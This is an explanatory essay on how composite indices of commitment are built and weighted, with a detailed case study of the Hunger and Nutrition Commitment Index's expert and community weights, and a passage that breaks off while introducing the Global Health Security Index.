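# Expert-panel indices that rate commitments to safety: weights, panel judgement and missing voices

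## How an index of commitment is built

A composite index combines several indicators with no common unit into a single score. Publishers use them to compare countries, companies or universities on qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as press freedom, corruption or readiness for a pandemic. The best known is the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Fewer indices rate commitment, meaning how firmly a government or company has bound itself to a public goal, such as ending hunger or keeping powerful AI systems from causing disasters.

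The publishers of these indices range from international bodies to campaigners. Saisana (2021), in *JRC Week on Composite Indicators and Scoreboards*, listed indices from the World Bank, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), Reporters Without Borders, the conservation group WWF and the anti-slavery foundation Walk Free, and said that most of the method's enthusiasts were among advocacy groups. The number of indices has grown fast. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites a 2006 review of more than 160 indices. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2011 inventory that listed over 400 for countries alone.

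People disagree about whether to combine indicators into an index. Supporters value the press attention that a single number attracts, and Becker and colleagues credit rankings with forcing governments and institutions to question their own standards. Opponents would publish the indicators side by side without combining them, because they consider any set of weights arbitrary. The OECD handbook leaves the dispute open and treats an index as a way to start a discussion.

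### Commitment, practice and outcome

Suppose a parliament passes a law that entitles every pupil to a free school lunch and budgets money for it. The law and the budget are commitments. Practice is whether kitchens serve the lunches, and the outcome is whether fewer children go undernourished. The outcome also depends on harvests, food prices and parents' wages, so the strength of the law alone doesn't show how well a country's children are fed.

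An index of governments' commitment to fighting hunger should therefore score the law and the budget, and leave the number of hungry children to a separate measure. But too many indices combine inputs with outputs, according to the OECD handbook, which gives the example of an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. The Good Country Index, which ranks 125 countries by what they contribute to the rest of humanity, also mixes the two. As Becker and colleagues describe it, the index counts the signing of treaties in the same total as pollution and wars, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score comes from signing many treaties or from polluting little.

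### From a concept to comparable scores

The handbook sets out ten steps for building an index. Six tasks within these steps determine most of the result: defining the concept, choosing indicators, normalising them, weighting them, aggregating them and testing the ranking. The other tasks are handling missing data, initially checking how the indicators correlate, comparing the index with other measures and presenting the results.

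The first and longest step is to define the concept and choose its indicators. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* allows up to two thirds of the project for this step. The builder splits the concept into dimensions, each a group of indicators that share a score. The guide recommends five to seven indicators per dimension, with a minimum of three.

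Index builders can only choose indicators for which data exist. Few hard figures are comparable across countries, so many builders rely on surveys and policy reviews. Missing data are also not always random. Rich households are less likely to report their income, and a company that doesn't disclose a safety test may have something to hide. Two builders can publish different rankings from the same evidence if one scores missing data as zero and the other substitutes the average of the other companies.

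Normalisation puts the indicators on one scale. The most common method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the group and divides by the range:

$$I = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $x$ is a body's raw value and $I$ is its normalised score, so the lowest body gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The OECD handbook's example is a United Nations index of technological achievement, reduced to 23 countries. Average schooling ranges from 7.1 years in Slovenia and Singapore to 12 in the United States, so Finland, with 10 years, scores (10 − 7.1) / (12 − 7.1), or 0.59. An extreme value can badly distort these scores. If we add an imaginary country with 20 years of schooling, Finland drops to 0.22, although its own schooling has not changed. The gap between Finland and the United States also shrinks, from 0.41 to 0.16, so schooling now does less to separate them.

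Ranks are not affected by extreme values, but they discard the distances between bodies. Many ratings of policies use categories such as "fully achieved", "partly achieved" and "not achieved", so somebody has to decide whether "partly achieved" earns half the points or a fifth of them. That decision is easy to overlook because it comes before anyone has discussed weights.

### Ways to set the weights

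Most index builders give every indicator the same weight. Equal weighting is still a judgement, and according to the OECD handbook it can hide the lack of any basis for choosing weights. When the equal weights apply to indicators rather than dimensions, a dimension with many indicators outweighs one with few, without anyone having to decide that it should. The index in *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* has 166 equally weighted indicators, and 57 of them concern the environment, which therefore carries 34% of the total weight.

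The usual alternative is to ask experts to set the weights. In budget allocation, each expert spreads 100 points over the indicators and the builder averages the results. The method is quick and easy to explain, but the handbook limits it to ten or twelve indicators because people start to contradict themselves when there are more. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever they think governments have neglected rather than to what matters most. It recommends choosing experts on biodiversity, not ornithologists, for a biodiversity index. At the top level, where someone has to weigh the economy against the environment, it considers "ordinary voters" the proper experts, but few people who build indices by panel have followed that advice.

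Pairwise comparison breaks the same judgement into smaller ones. The expert compares two indicators at a time and states which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Eight indicators make 28 pairs. Seven well-chosen comparisons would be enough to fix the weights, but the extra ones let the builder detect inconsistent answers, such as ranking patents above exports, exports above schooling and schooling above patents. A matrix calculation then produces the weights and a measure of how inconsistent the answers were.

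Some builders derive the weights from the data. In principal component analysis, the weights come from the combinations of indicators along which the bodies differ most. Indicators that move together get large weights, and an indicator that moves on its own gets a small one, however much it matters. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that such weights reflect no view about what is valuable, which makes them hard to interpret or to defend in public. They add that the builders of a well-known index of market regulation gave the method up for a simpler one. In another data-driven method, "benefit of the doubt", a computer finds the weights that give each country its highest possible score. No government can then complain of unfair weights, but in the handbook's example Finland, Sweden and the United States all get a perfect score.

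The public can also set the weights. Opinion polls usually ask how concerned people are about each issue, because dividing 100 points among the issues is hard to do over the telephone. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* reports that the OECD asks individuals directly to rate the dimensions of life for its Better Life Index.

The choice of weighting method can change the rankings, as the OECD handbook showed by applying five methods to its 23 countries. Technology exports received 6% of the weight under factor analysis, a close relative of principal components, and 21% under pairwise comparison. Finland ranked first under all five methods, but South Korea rose from fifth with equal weights to second with pairwise comparison, while the Netherlands fell from sixth to eleventh.

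### Three bodies, three winners

In an invented example, bodies A, B and C each have scores between 0 and 1 for written promises, practice and outside verification. A scores high on promises and low on practice, and C is the reverse. B has middling scores on all three dimensions, but its verification score is the highest of the three bodies.

| | Promises | Practice | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
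| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Equal weights put B first, with 0.567 against 0.533 for both A and C. If promises get half the weight and the other two dimensions a quarter each, A comes first with 0.625, ahead of B on 0.550 and C on 0.475. If practice gets half instead, C comes first with 0.625, ahead of B on 0.575 and A on 0.475. All three weightings are easy to defend. A publisher who puts promises first will pick one, a publisher who distrusts promises will pick another, and each can truthfully report that the index follows its stated method. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005) acknowledged in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, a forerunner of the handbook, that people can use such choices to manipulate the results.

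### Stated weight and real influence

In the equal-weight ranking, each dimension carries a third of the weight, yet the totals have a correlation of 1 with verification and no correlation with practice. A and C have opposite profiles on promises and practice, so those two dimensions nearly cancel when the builder adds them up, leaving verification to separate the bodies. Three bodies are too few for any statistical conclusion, but the same arithmetic applies to large indices.

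Paruolo and colleagues proposed measuring this by how much the spread of the final scores would shrink, on average, if one indicator were held fixed. When the indicator and the total are linearly related, this equals the squared correlation between them. In their example, a university dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, puts all three on a scale with the same spread, and gives each a third of the weight. Teaching and administration scores correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. The squared correlation with the total is then 5/22, or 0.23, for publications and 289/440, or 0.66, for each of the others. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although they have the same weight.

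The gap arises because correlated indicators reinforce each other, as in the dean's case, and because indicators differ in how much their scores vary between companies. If every company has published a safety policy and every policy earns 0.8, that indicator cannot change any company's place in the ranking, whatever its weight.

Real indices show the same gap between an indicator's weight and its influence on the score. The 2009 HDI gave income and life expectancy a third of the weight each, adult literacy two ninths and school enrolment one ninth. Paruolo and colleagues found that fixing any one of the four would cut the variance of the scores by roughly 77 to 84%. They called the weights "little more than cosmetic" because the indicators were so closely correlated. In the Sustainable Society Index, two of the five dimensions had equal weights of two sevenths, but fixing one would have removed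 67% of the variance and fixing the other only 9%, because some dimensions rose where others fell.

Becker and colleagues found both patterns again. The Resource Governance Index rates 58 countries on how openly they run their oil, gas and mining sectors. Its builders gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other dimensions 0.2 each, but reporting practices had only 0.30 of the influence on the index, slightly more than the 0.28 for the safeguards dimension. The Good Country Index weights its seven dimensions equally, yet peace and security had under 2% of the influence and culture had 24%.

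Adjusting the weights often fails to give each dimension its intended influence. In the Resource Governance Index, Becker and colleagues had to give safeguards a negative weight for reporting practices to have their intended influence, so a country would lose points for having better safeguards. Paruolo and colleagues found the same problem in most of the indices they examined. They advise publishing each dimension's real influence next to its weight, and keeping dimensions separate when doing well on one tends to go with doing badly on another. A, B and C are such a case, and for them a table of nine scores is more informative than any total.

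### Weights as rates of exchange

In a weighted average, the weights set how large a gain on one component must be to make up for a loss on another. Kovacic's *Weighting methods*, a set of JRC training slides, lists this trade-off as a second meaning of weight, alongside importance. With weights of 50/25/25, a gain of 0.1 on promises makes up for a loss of 0.2 on practice. This is called compensation, and it has no limit within the scale. If A's practice score fell from 0.3 to zero, A would still tie with B at 0.550.

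The point caused a long dispute over the HDI. Adding income to life expectancy in one index puts a money value on a year of life, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains, and the reports that carried the HDI had never discussed that value. In 2010 its publishers changed the rule for combining the three parts. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, showed that the new rule greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, which most users would not have noticed. Francisco Rodríguez defended the index, arguing that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that it was incorrect to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez also criticised the old HDI for assuming constant trade-offs, which makes no sense if trade-offs are irrelevant. Ravallion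 seems to have the stronger argument, because the formula implies a rate of exchange whether or not anyone calculates it.

The rule that the HDI adopted was the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores where the ordinary average adds them:

$$G = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_n^{w_n}$$

Here the $x$ are the scores and the $w$ their weights, which sum to 1. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four indicators. The ordinary average is 6 for both, but the geometric mean is 2.14 for the lopsided country and 6 for the even one. The geometric mean also changes what is worth improving, because one more point on a weak indicator raises the lopsided country's total by 19%, while one more point on any indicator raises the even country's by 4%.

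For A, B and C, switching from the ordinary average to the geometric mean matters nearly as much as changing the weights. With weights of 50/25/25, A still leads B under the geometric mean, by 0.558 to 0.548, but its lead shrinks from 0.075 to about 0.01. With 25/50/25, B takes first place from C. A zero on any dimension also makes the whole score zero, so A could no longer abandon practice and stay level. This is awkward in a new field, where many bodies score zero on at least one dimension. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which rates countries, keeps the ordinary average for a similar reason, arguing that letting high scores offset low ones remains useful while policy is at an early stage.

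| Rule | Promises/practice/verification | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | equal | 0.533 | 0.567 | 0.533 | B |
| Average | 50/25/25 | 0.625 | 0.550 | 0.475 | A |
| Average | 25/50/25 | 0.475 | 0.575 | 0.625 | C |
| Geometric mean | 50/25/25 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.424 | A |
| Geometric mean | 25/50/25 | 0.424 | 0.573 | 0.558 | B |
| Sum of ranks (lowest wins) | equal | 6.5 | 5 | 6.5 | B |

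The last row adds up each body's rank on the three dimensions, using only the order of the bodies. B comes second on promises, second on practice and first on verification, for a sum of 5. A and C tie for second on verification, so each gets a rank of 2.5 there, and both finish on 6.5. B wins even if promises carry half the weight, because A's big lead on promises now counts as only one place.

Ranks have their own defect, because removing one country can reverse the order of the others. The handbook illustrates this with seven indicators and four countries. Country a wins with 13 points, ahead of b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. If d is removed, c wins with 8, ahead of b with 7 and a with 6, although nothing about these three has changed. This is a serious problem for an index of companies, where the list of firms can change from one edition to the next. The handbook's alternative compares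 the bodies two at a time and counts the indicators that favour each. This lets weights mean importance, as most people assume they do, but the results can be circular, with a ahead of b, b ahead of c and c ahead of a.

### Testing the ranking

Sensitivity analysis means rebuilding the index with other defensible choices to see how much the ranks change. A thorough analysis varies the weights, normalisation, treatment of missing data and aggregation rule together, hundreds or thousands of times, and reports a range of ranks for each body.

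Sensitivity analysis identifies the ranks that depend on the builder's choices. These are usually in the middle of the table, while the top and bottom ranks change little. *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which covers 185 economies, ran 1,000 simulations and found the uncertainty concentrated in the middle. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* found mid-table ranks the most exposed to changes in its weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and in its aggregation rule. Readers of either index can take the highest and lowest ranks fairly seriously, but have little reason to make much of the difference between 60th and 70th place.

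A ranking can also seem stable because the test changed the weights too little. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient, moved its two heaviest weights by five percentage points each way and found rank correlations above 0.99. But the handbook's methods differed by 15 points on the weight for technology exports alone, so a range of five covers only part of what reasonable people might choose. Switching the index to the geometric mean moved ranks by about one place on average, which is better evidence of stability. Some rankings change even when the weights move only slightly. Starting from equal weights, moving less than five points from practice to promises puts A ahead of B, and moving less than seven the other way puts C first.

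A ranking can also be stable because its dimensions are highly correlated. The maritime index gave almost the same ranks with equal weights as with weights from principal components, and all 1,000 of its simulations stayed close to the published order. But two of its three dimensions correlate at 0.96, and dimensions that similar will rank countries the same way under nearly any weights. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the weights were right.

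Reweighting also leaves the scores themselves unchanged. If one reviewer grades everybody low, or a whole panel overlooks the same fault, the error remains in every simulation. The OECD handbook says robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index. An index that scored only the wording of company policies could keep the same ranking through a thousand reweightings without showing whether any company had kept its word. The handbook suggests using the statistics to question the concept, by working out what the available indicators do measure well and then asking whether that is useful to know.

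## Governments and hunger: one index, three sets of weights

The Hunger and Nutrition Commitment Index (HANCI) ranks governments by their commitment to reducing hunger and undernutrition. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, launched it in April 2013 with money from the British and Irish aid programmes. Its builders used equal weights, but they also asked two other groups, local experts and people who live with hunger, to set their own. They published the raw data, so anyone can work out how other weights would change the ranking.

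*The Hunger And Nutrition Commitment Index (HANCI 2012)* (te Lintelo, Haddad and colleagues, 2013) scored government action and left out the number of hungry people, so that no government would be credited with a fall it did not cause or blamed for a rise it could not prevent. Guatemala came first although 48% of its children under five are stunted (too short for their age, usually after long undernutrition). Guinea-Bissau came last with a stunting rate of 28%.

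### From 22 indicators to a rank

HANCI covers 45 developing countries and has two sub-indices, one with ten indicators of commitment to reducing hunger and one with twelve indicators of commitment to improving nutrition. It separates the two because a child with a full stomach can still be undernourished, for instance if dirty water causes repeated diarrhoea. Both sub-indices have the same three dimensions: policies and programmes, laws, and public spending.

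The researchers put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the indicators within each dimension. They then ranked the 45 countries on each of the six dimensions, giving the best country 45 points, the next 44 and so on, with tied countries all getting the higher number. They added up each country's points, for a maximum of 270. Guatemala scored 240, Malawi 222 and Guinea-Bissau 74.

Te Lintelo and colleagues chose ranks because the indicators mix percentages with categories and yes-or-no answers. The drawback is that the points are purely relative. Some government comes first even if all of them are doing badly, and a government that improves keeps the same rank if the others improve as fast. They accept this and advise judging a government's progress by its raw indicators.

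A country's overall rank can hide a large gap between its hunger and nutrition ranks. Nepal ranked 18th overall, but 3rd for nutrition and 34th for hunger. South Africa ranked 2nd for hunger and 36th for nutrition.

Not all of the 22 indicators measure commitment. Some clearly do, such as a constitutional right to food or a plan with dated targets. One counts how often words such as "malnutrition" and "stunting" appear per page of the national development plan. Others measure services that people already receive: clean water, sanitation, vitamin A supplements for children and skilled care during pregnancy. The report calls skilled care during pregnancy an outcome indicator. A country that laid its water pipes decades ago scores well on clean water whatever its current government intends.

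The indicators also barely measure how well governments carry out their policies, which the builders regard as a problem for all indices of this kind. Zambia got full marks for having a nutrition budget line, but the fund earmarked for nutrition came to only $1.2 million in 2012, and actual payments often fell short by half.

### What equal weights did

Each of the six dimensions carries a sixth of the total weight, but they contain very different numbers of indicators.

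| Sub-index | Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Policies and programmes | 4 | 1/24 |
| Hunger | Laws | 4 | 1/24 |
| Hunger | Spending | 2 | 1/12 |
| Nutrition | Policies and programmes | 10 | 1/60 |
| Nutrition | Laws | 1 | 1/6 |
| Nutrition | Spending | 1 | 1/6 |

Access to clean water is one of the ten nutrition policies, so it counts for a sixtieth of the index. The only indicator of nutrition spending is whether the government has a separate budget line for it, and that counts for a sixth, ten times as much. The only nutrition law in the index restricts the marketing of baby formula. Together the budget line and the formula law make up a third of the index, as much as the eight indicators of hunger policies and hunger laws combined.

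Uganda, for example, had no nutrition budget line, and 72% of its people had clean water. On the published data, opening a budget line, which is an accounting change, would have earned it 23 more points and lifted it from 20th place to 12th. Raising access to clean water to 98%, the level in Brazil and the highest of the 45 countries, would have taken years of construction and earned it 7 points, lifting it to 14th. Those 7 points would have moved Uganda up six places because scores in the middle of the table are close together.

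The budget-line indicator is also crude. Twenty countries got the full mark, three got half for nutrition money inside the budgets of particular ministries, and 22 got zero. The researchers also gave a zero when they could find no information, so a government with a budget line that nobody outside the country had documented would have scored the same as one with no budget line.

Te Lintelo and colleagues knew that the indicators would have unequal weights. They preferred to keep many indicators where data existed rather than cut every dimension to match the one with the fewest. That is reasonable for coverage, but it means that the weight of each indicator depended on how much data was available. No comparable figures existed for what countries spend on nutrition, for example, so a single yes-or-no question determined the score for that whole dimension.

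### How robust the ranking is

The builders tested the ranking by constructing the index in six other ways. Two versions kept the three dimensions but changed the normalisation or used ranks throughout. Two others dropped the dimensions and weighted all 22 indicators equally. The last two used statistical methods (principal components and factor analysis) to set the weights. For each version, the table gives the ranks of five countries and the rank correlation with the published index, where 1 means an identical order.

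| Version | Correlation | Senegal | Togo | Tanzania | Vietnam | Madagascar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published index | | 21 | 32 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| Other normalisation | 0.99 | 15 | 33 | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| Ranks throughout | 0.98 | 18 | 31 | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Equal indicators, ranks | 0.95 | 23 | 33 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| Equal indicators, scores | 0.94 | 24 | 33 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Principal components | 0.76 | 3 | 13 | 32 | 8 | 15 |
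| Factor analysis | 0.79 | 12 | 23 | 25 | 14 | 9 |

Te Lintelo and colleagues concluded that the rankings are robust, because every correlation was above 0.7 and statistically significant. Significance is a very weak test here, because it only rules out that two rankings of the same countries on the same data are unrelated. With weights from principal components, ten of the 45 countries moved ten places or more, and the average move was about seven places. Senegal rose from 21st to 3rd and Togo from 32nd to 13th, while Tanzania fell from 8th to 32nd.

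The new weights explain only part of Tanzania's fall. The two statistical versions also dropped the dimensions and summed scores instead of ranks, and those changes alone took Tanzania to 16th. The fair comparison is therefore with the version that sums equally weighted indicators. Compared with that version, the new weights lowered Tanzania by another 16 places. For Senegal and Togo, the weights account for the whole move.

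Statistical weights are hard to defend in public and, as the builders point out, can change from one edition to the next. These are good reasons not to use them, so Senegal's jump from 21st to 3rd place doesn't show that 21st was wrong. But equal weights for indicators are no harder to defend than equal weights for dimensions, and between the two versions that use only ranks, that choice alone moved Vietnam from 17th to 10th and Madagascar from 5th to 11th. The version that adds equally weighted scores correlates at 0.94 with the published index, yet it brings Vietnam, Bangladesh and Cambodia into the top ten.

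The ranking is so sensitive to the weights because the indicators are only weakly correlated. Their average correlation is 0.09, and 81 of the 231 pairs are negatively correlated, though none of these negative correlations is statistically significant. The principal components analysis took nine components to summarise the 22 indicators. A government that does well on one kind of commitment often does poorly on another, so the weights matter a great deal in HANCI, whereas the parts of the Human Development Index were so closely correlated that its weights hardly mattered.

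Te Lintelo and colleagues traced some of the negative correlations to Brazil, China, Peru and South Africa, which have less hunger than the other countries in the index. A government may spend a smaller share of its budget on farming because fewer of its people depend on farming, and the index then scores this lower spending as weaker commitment.

"Robust" therefore fits the normalisation and the two ends of the table, but not the weights or most countries in between. Guatemala never fell below 6th in any version, Malawi never left the top three, and Guinea-Bissau never rose above 39th.

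None of the six tests changed the indicators, but an earlier IDS index gives some idea of how much the choice of indicators matters. The Hunger Reduction Commitment Index of 2011 covered only hunger and rated 21 countries on nine indicators across the same three dimensions. Te Lintelo, Haddad and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the commitment to reduce hunger*, reported that its rankings were robust to the choice of weights and ranking method. The Gambia ranked in the top five and China in the bottom five. For HANCI's hunger half, the researchers dropped two of the nine indicators and added three. China then ranked 7th of 45 and the Gambia 24th. Newer data and the larger group of countries may explain some of this reversal, but a test of weights alone could not have revealed it.

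### What the experts said

Official data give little information about how a policy works in practice, so the team also surveyed 133 experts, 53 in Malawi and 40 each in Bangladesh and Zambia. Local partner organisations chose the experts, who each answered more than 30 questions about their own government, mostly on a scale from 1 (very strong commitment) to 5 (very weak). The team did not use the answers in the ranking.

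Of the 133 people on a panel that was supposed to be balanced, 42 worked for the governments they were rating. Another 37 came from charities and civil society, 24 from aid donors and 21 from universities and research institutes. The panel had 102 men and 31 women, although hunger, according to the report, falls more heavily on women.

In all three countries the experts thought their government was more committed to fighting hunger than to improving nutrition. They gave their worst marks for incentives, because officials and agencies seldom gained from success or suffered for failure. The average mark for incentives on hunger was 3.66 in Malawi, 3.99 in Bangladesh and 4.01 in Zambia. None of the 22 indicators in the ranking covers these incentives.

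Some of the survey's scoring is debatable. The builders counted hunger spending that rose and fell with elections as a good sign, because it suggested governments were listening to voters. They acknowledged that a cynic would call this buying votes. Malawi's hunger budget got a strong 1.80 on this question, but another panel could reasonably have reversed the scale.

Malawi also got the best marks for its policies on hunger, averaging 2.34 against 2.80 in Bangladesh and 2.79 in Zambia. Te Lintelo and colleagues observe that this fits the ranking, where Malawi came 2nd, Bangladesh 12th and Zambia 17th, but say they did not design the survey to check it. The agreement is weak evidence because government officials made up 24 of the 53 experts in Malawi, against 7 of 40 in Bangladesh and 11 of 40 in Zambia, and the report does not show whether officials gave more favourable marks than the other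 experts. Each panel also rated only its own country, so a better average could reflect a more lenient panel rather than a more committed government.

### A hundred marbles

The experts also stated in a questionnaire how much weight policies, laws and spending should each get. For the affected communities, the team devised an exercise that required no reading or arithmetic. A facilitator drew three circles in the sand, one for each dimension, and explained what they stood for. The group then discussed how to divide 100 marbles among the circles, first for hunger and then for nutrition, and the facilitator recorded the discussion and the final count.

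The exercise took place in 16 communities, eight in Bangladesh and four each in Malawi and Zambia. The communities included small farmers, landless labourers, slum dwellers and indigenous people. Men and women met separately where possible, in groups of 7 to 20. Local charities and district officials helped choose the communities.

| Who set the weights | Policies | Laws | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
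| HANCI's builders | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Bangladesh, experts | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Bangladesh, communities | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Malawi, experts | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Malawi, communities | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Zambia, experts | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| Zambia, communities | 40% | 20% | 40% |

None of the six groups chose nearly equal weights. All six gave laws less than a quarter of the weight, and all but the Zambian communities put policies clearly first. Experts and communities nearly agreed in Malawi. The widest gap was over spending in Bangladesh, where experts gave it 37% and communities 23%. This gap is probably real, since communities in all four Bangladeshi locations gave spending less weight than the experts did, for both hunger and nutrition.

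The averages don't show the large differences between places and between men and women. Kamanga and Mutendere are both townships of Lusaka, Zambia's capital, yet on hunger Kamanga gave 55 marbles to spending and Mutendere gave 28. Each national figure for Malawi and Zambia comes from only four communities, so choosing a different village or township could have changed the result.

In Bangladesh, men gave policies 63 marbles for hunger and women gave them 50. For nutrition, men gave them 38 and women 60. Men and women in Malawi gave identical weights for hunger, but for nutrition men gave laws 32 marbles and women gave them 17. The differences in Zambia were smaller. The largest for nutrition was in spending, to which men gave 44 marbles and women 38.

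The recorded discussions explain some of these numbers. Women in Nilphamari, a hunger-prone district in northern Bangladesh, gave laws 44 marbles for hunger, while the men gave them 16. The women wanted a law they could use against employers who paid women less than men. Men in Dhaka gave laws 58 marbles for nutrition because they worried about adulterated food and harmful preservatives. In Malawi, people gave laws few marbles because they did not know of any that protected them from hunger. Women in Kasungu district gave laws 15 and said the money could go towards telling them whether such laws existed. A low weight for laws may therefore reflect how little people had heard about them.

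The three circles also overlapped in meaning, because most programmes cost money. Bangladeshi groups who wanted jobs and safety nets put their marbles on policies, while Zambian groups who wanted relief food and cheaper maize meal put theirs on spending. Both were asking for practical help, so part of the difference between the two countries may come from which circle seemed to fit that help. The instructions may also have influenced people's choices, because they included examples of a policy (subsidised food in the village) and a law (a right to food) but none of spending.

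### Three rankings from the same data

Neither the marbles nor the experts' weights affected the published ranking. It uses the weights of a few researchers at IDS, although the builders said they ran the exercise to avoid imposing those researchers' preferences. The sensitivity analysis left out the other weights, but visitors to the HANCI website could apply them with an interactive tool, which according to te Lintelo and colleagues showed how the schemes produce "divergent country rankings".

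The published data are detailed enough to fill part of the gap. The next table shows the nutrition half of the index recalculated for all 45 countries with the weights from Bangladesh, where experts and communities disagreed most.

| Country | Equal weights | Experts' weights | Communities' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gambia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mozambique | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Malawi | 5 | 3 | 3 |
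| Philippines | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Peru | 11 | 16 | 23 |
| Vietnam | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Rwanda | 21 | 14 | 17 |

Guatemala and the Gambia stay on top whoever sets the weights. Peru and the Philippines tie for 11th with equal weights, but the Philippines ranks 16 places above Peru with the weights chosen by Bangladeshi villagers and slum dwellers. These communities cared more about nutrition policies, which were strong in the Philippines and weak in Peru, than about a nutrition budget line, which only Peru had.

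The communities' weights would have been hard to use in the official ranking, because an index of 45 countries needs one set of weights and groups in three countries had produced three different sets. Applying Bangladeshi weights to Peru is no fairer to Peruvians than applying a researcher's. Te Lintelo and colleagues also warn that the weights are specific to the communities that chose them. These are good reasons for caution, but they also apply to equal weights, which none of the people consulted had chosen.

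Even if the marbles had counted, they would have captured only a small part of what people said. The communities could divide weight among three dimensions that the researchers had fixed in advance, but could not add a fourth or change an indicator. Many of them wanted work, which none of the 22 indicators covers. Bangladeshi groups asked for jobs in the garment industry and free vocational training for women. Zambians in Lusaka asked for job creation, skills training and credit, and some Malawians wanted help to start small businesses.

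People also complained about who received the help. In Bangladesh they said that local politicians manipulated the lists for food ration cards and that farmers had to pay bribes to get through the paperwork for subsidies. In Malawi they valued the government's fertiliser and seed subsidy, but said that the coupons went mostly to better-off families and that traditional leaders were involved in the abuse. One woman in Kasungu said that people who were not well known usually got nothing. Malawi ranked 2nd in the index. None of the 22 indicators measures who gets the subsidised fertiliser and seed, so no choice of weights could have made the country's score reflect her complaint.

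### The index's effect on policy

HANCI's builders hoped that a credible ranking would help campaigners pressure governments into doing more. Their 2013 report includes a plan for tracking whether this happened. They expected the findings to reach decision-makers, hoped that governments would respond to their rank, and would have loved governments to announce new laws, programmes or spending to improve their scores. The plan also describes desired results for donors, campaigners, academics and journalists. Its spaces for evidence contain only question marks for the communities that took part in the research.

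A government may respond to its score without doing anything about hunger. As the Ugandan figures show, the easiest way to move up the ranking was to open a budget line. A better test of the index would be whether high commitment leads to lower stunting later. The first edition could not show that, because it compared commitment in 2012 with changes in stunting over the previous two decades.

IDS researchers later studied HANCI's effect on policy by process tracing, a method that breaks a causal claim into steps and looks for evidence of each one. Punton and Welle (2015) drew on an early attempt that looked at HANCI and policy change in Tanzania. In the main study, *Assessing the Policy Impact of 'Indicators'*, te Lintelo, Munslow and colleagues (2016) observed that people often assume such indices influence policy but rarely check. According to an extract published by BetterEvaluation, the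 researchers first set out a general theory of how an index influences policy elites, then used HANCI as a single case to test whether the steps were present and worked as expected.

Te Lintelo, Munslow and colleagues traced the index's policy impact in Bangladesh, Malawi, Nepal and Zambia and at the global level (*Process Tracing the Policy Impact of 'Indicators'*, 2019). They concluded that its influence depended heavily on fair relations between an index's producers and its users, and that such relations can overcome serious political objections to ranking countries. IDS's *Beyond 'Politics by Numbers'* (2017) likewise recommends partnerships between researchers and civil society organisations.

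This is plausible, since a ranking has no effect until somebody in the country uses it. But process tracing can show that an index contributed to a decision without showing how much, and a single case cannot establish that other indices work the same way. The researchers were also assessing their own work, since Te Lintelo and his colleague Rajith Lakshman had helped to build HANCI. The British and Irish governments funded both the index and *Assessing the Policy Impact of ‘Indicators’*.

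## Pandemic preparedness: the Global Health Security Index before and after Covid-19

HANCI's first edition could not show whether governments with high scores go on to reduce hunger. Covid-19 provided that kind of test for the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which was published in October 2019 and scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and contain disease outbreaks. The first reports of Covid-19 came from China that December, and researchers soon began to compare countries' scores with their deaths from the disease.

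Most of the index rates capacity, meaning what a country could do in an outbreak with its current laboratories, plans and staff. Only one of its six dimensions is mainly about commitment, and it covers areas such as treaties, cross-border agreements and plans to pay for preparedness.

### How the 2019 index was made

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index, and the Economist Intelligence Unit did the research. *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) describes 140 questions, many of them answered yes or no. The questions feed 34 indicators in six dimensions: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment. The risk environment covers conditions that can make any outbreak worse,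 such as unstable politics, distrust of government and poor roads. The researchers used only published documents and data. They invited all 195 governments to check the results, and 16 replied.

A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries advised on the content and set the weights. About half worked for governments that the index rated. Two came from the Gates Foundation, which helped pay for the index, and one from the Economist Intelligence Unit itself. The panel met in London in 2017 to discuss which capacities to include and again in 2019 for a weighting exercise, according to the GHS Index's *International Panel of Experts*.

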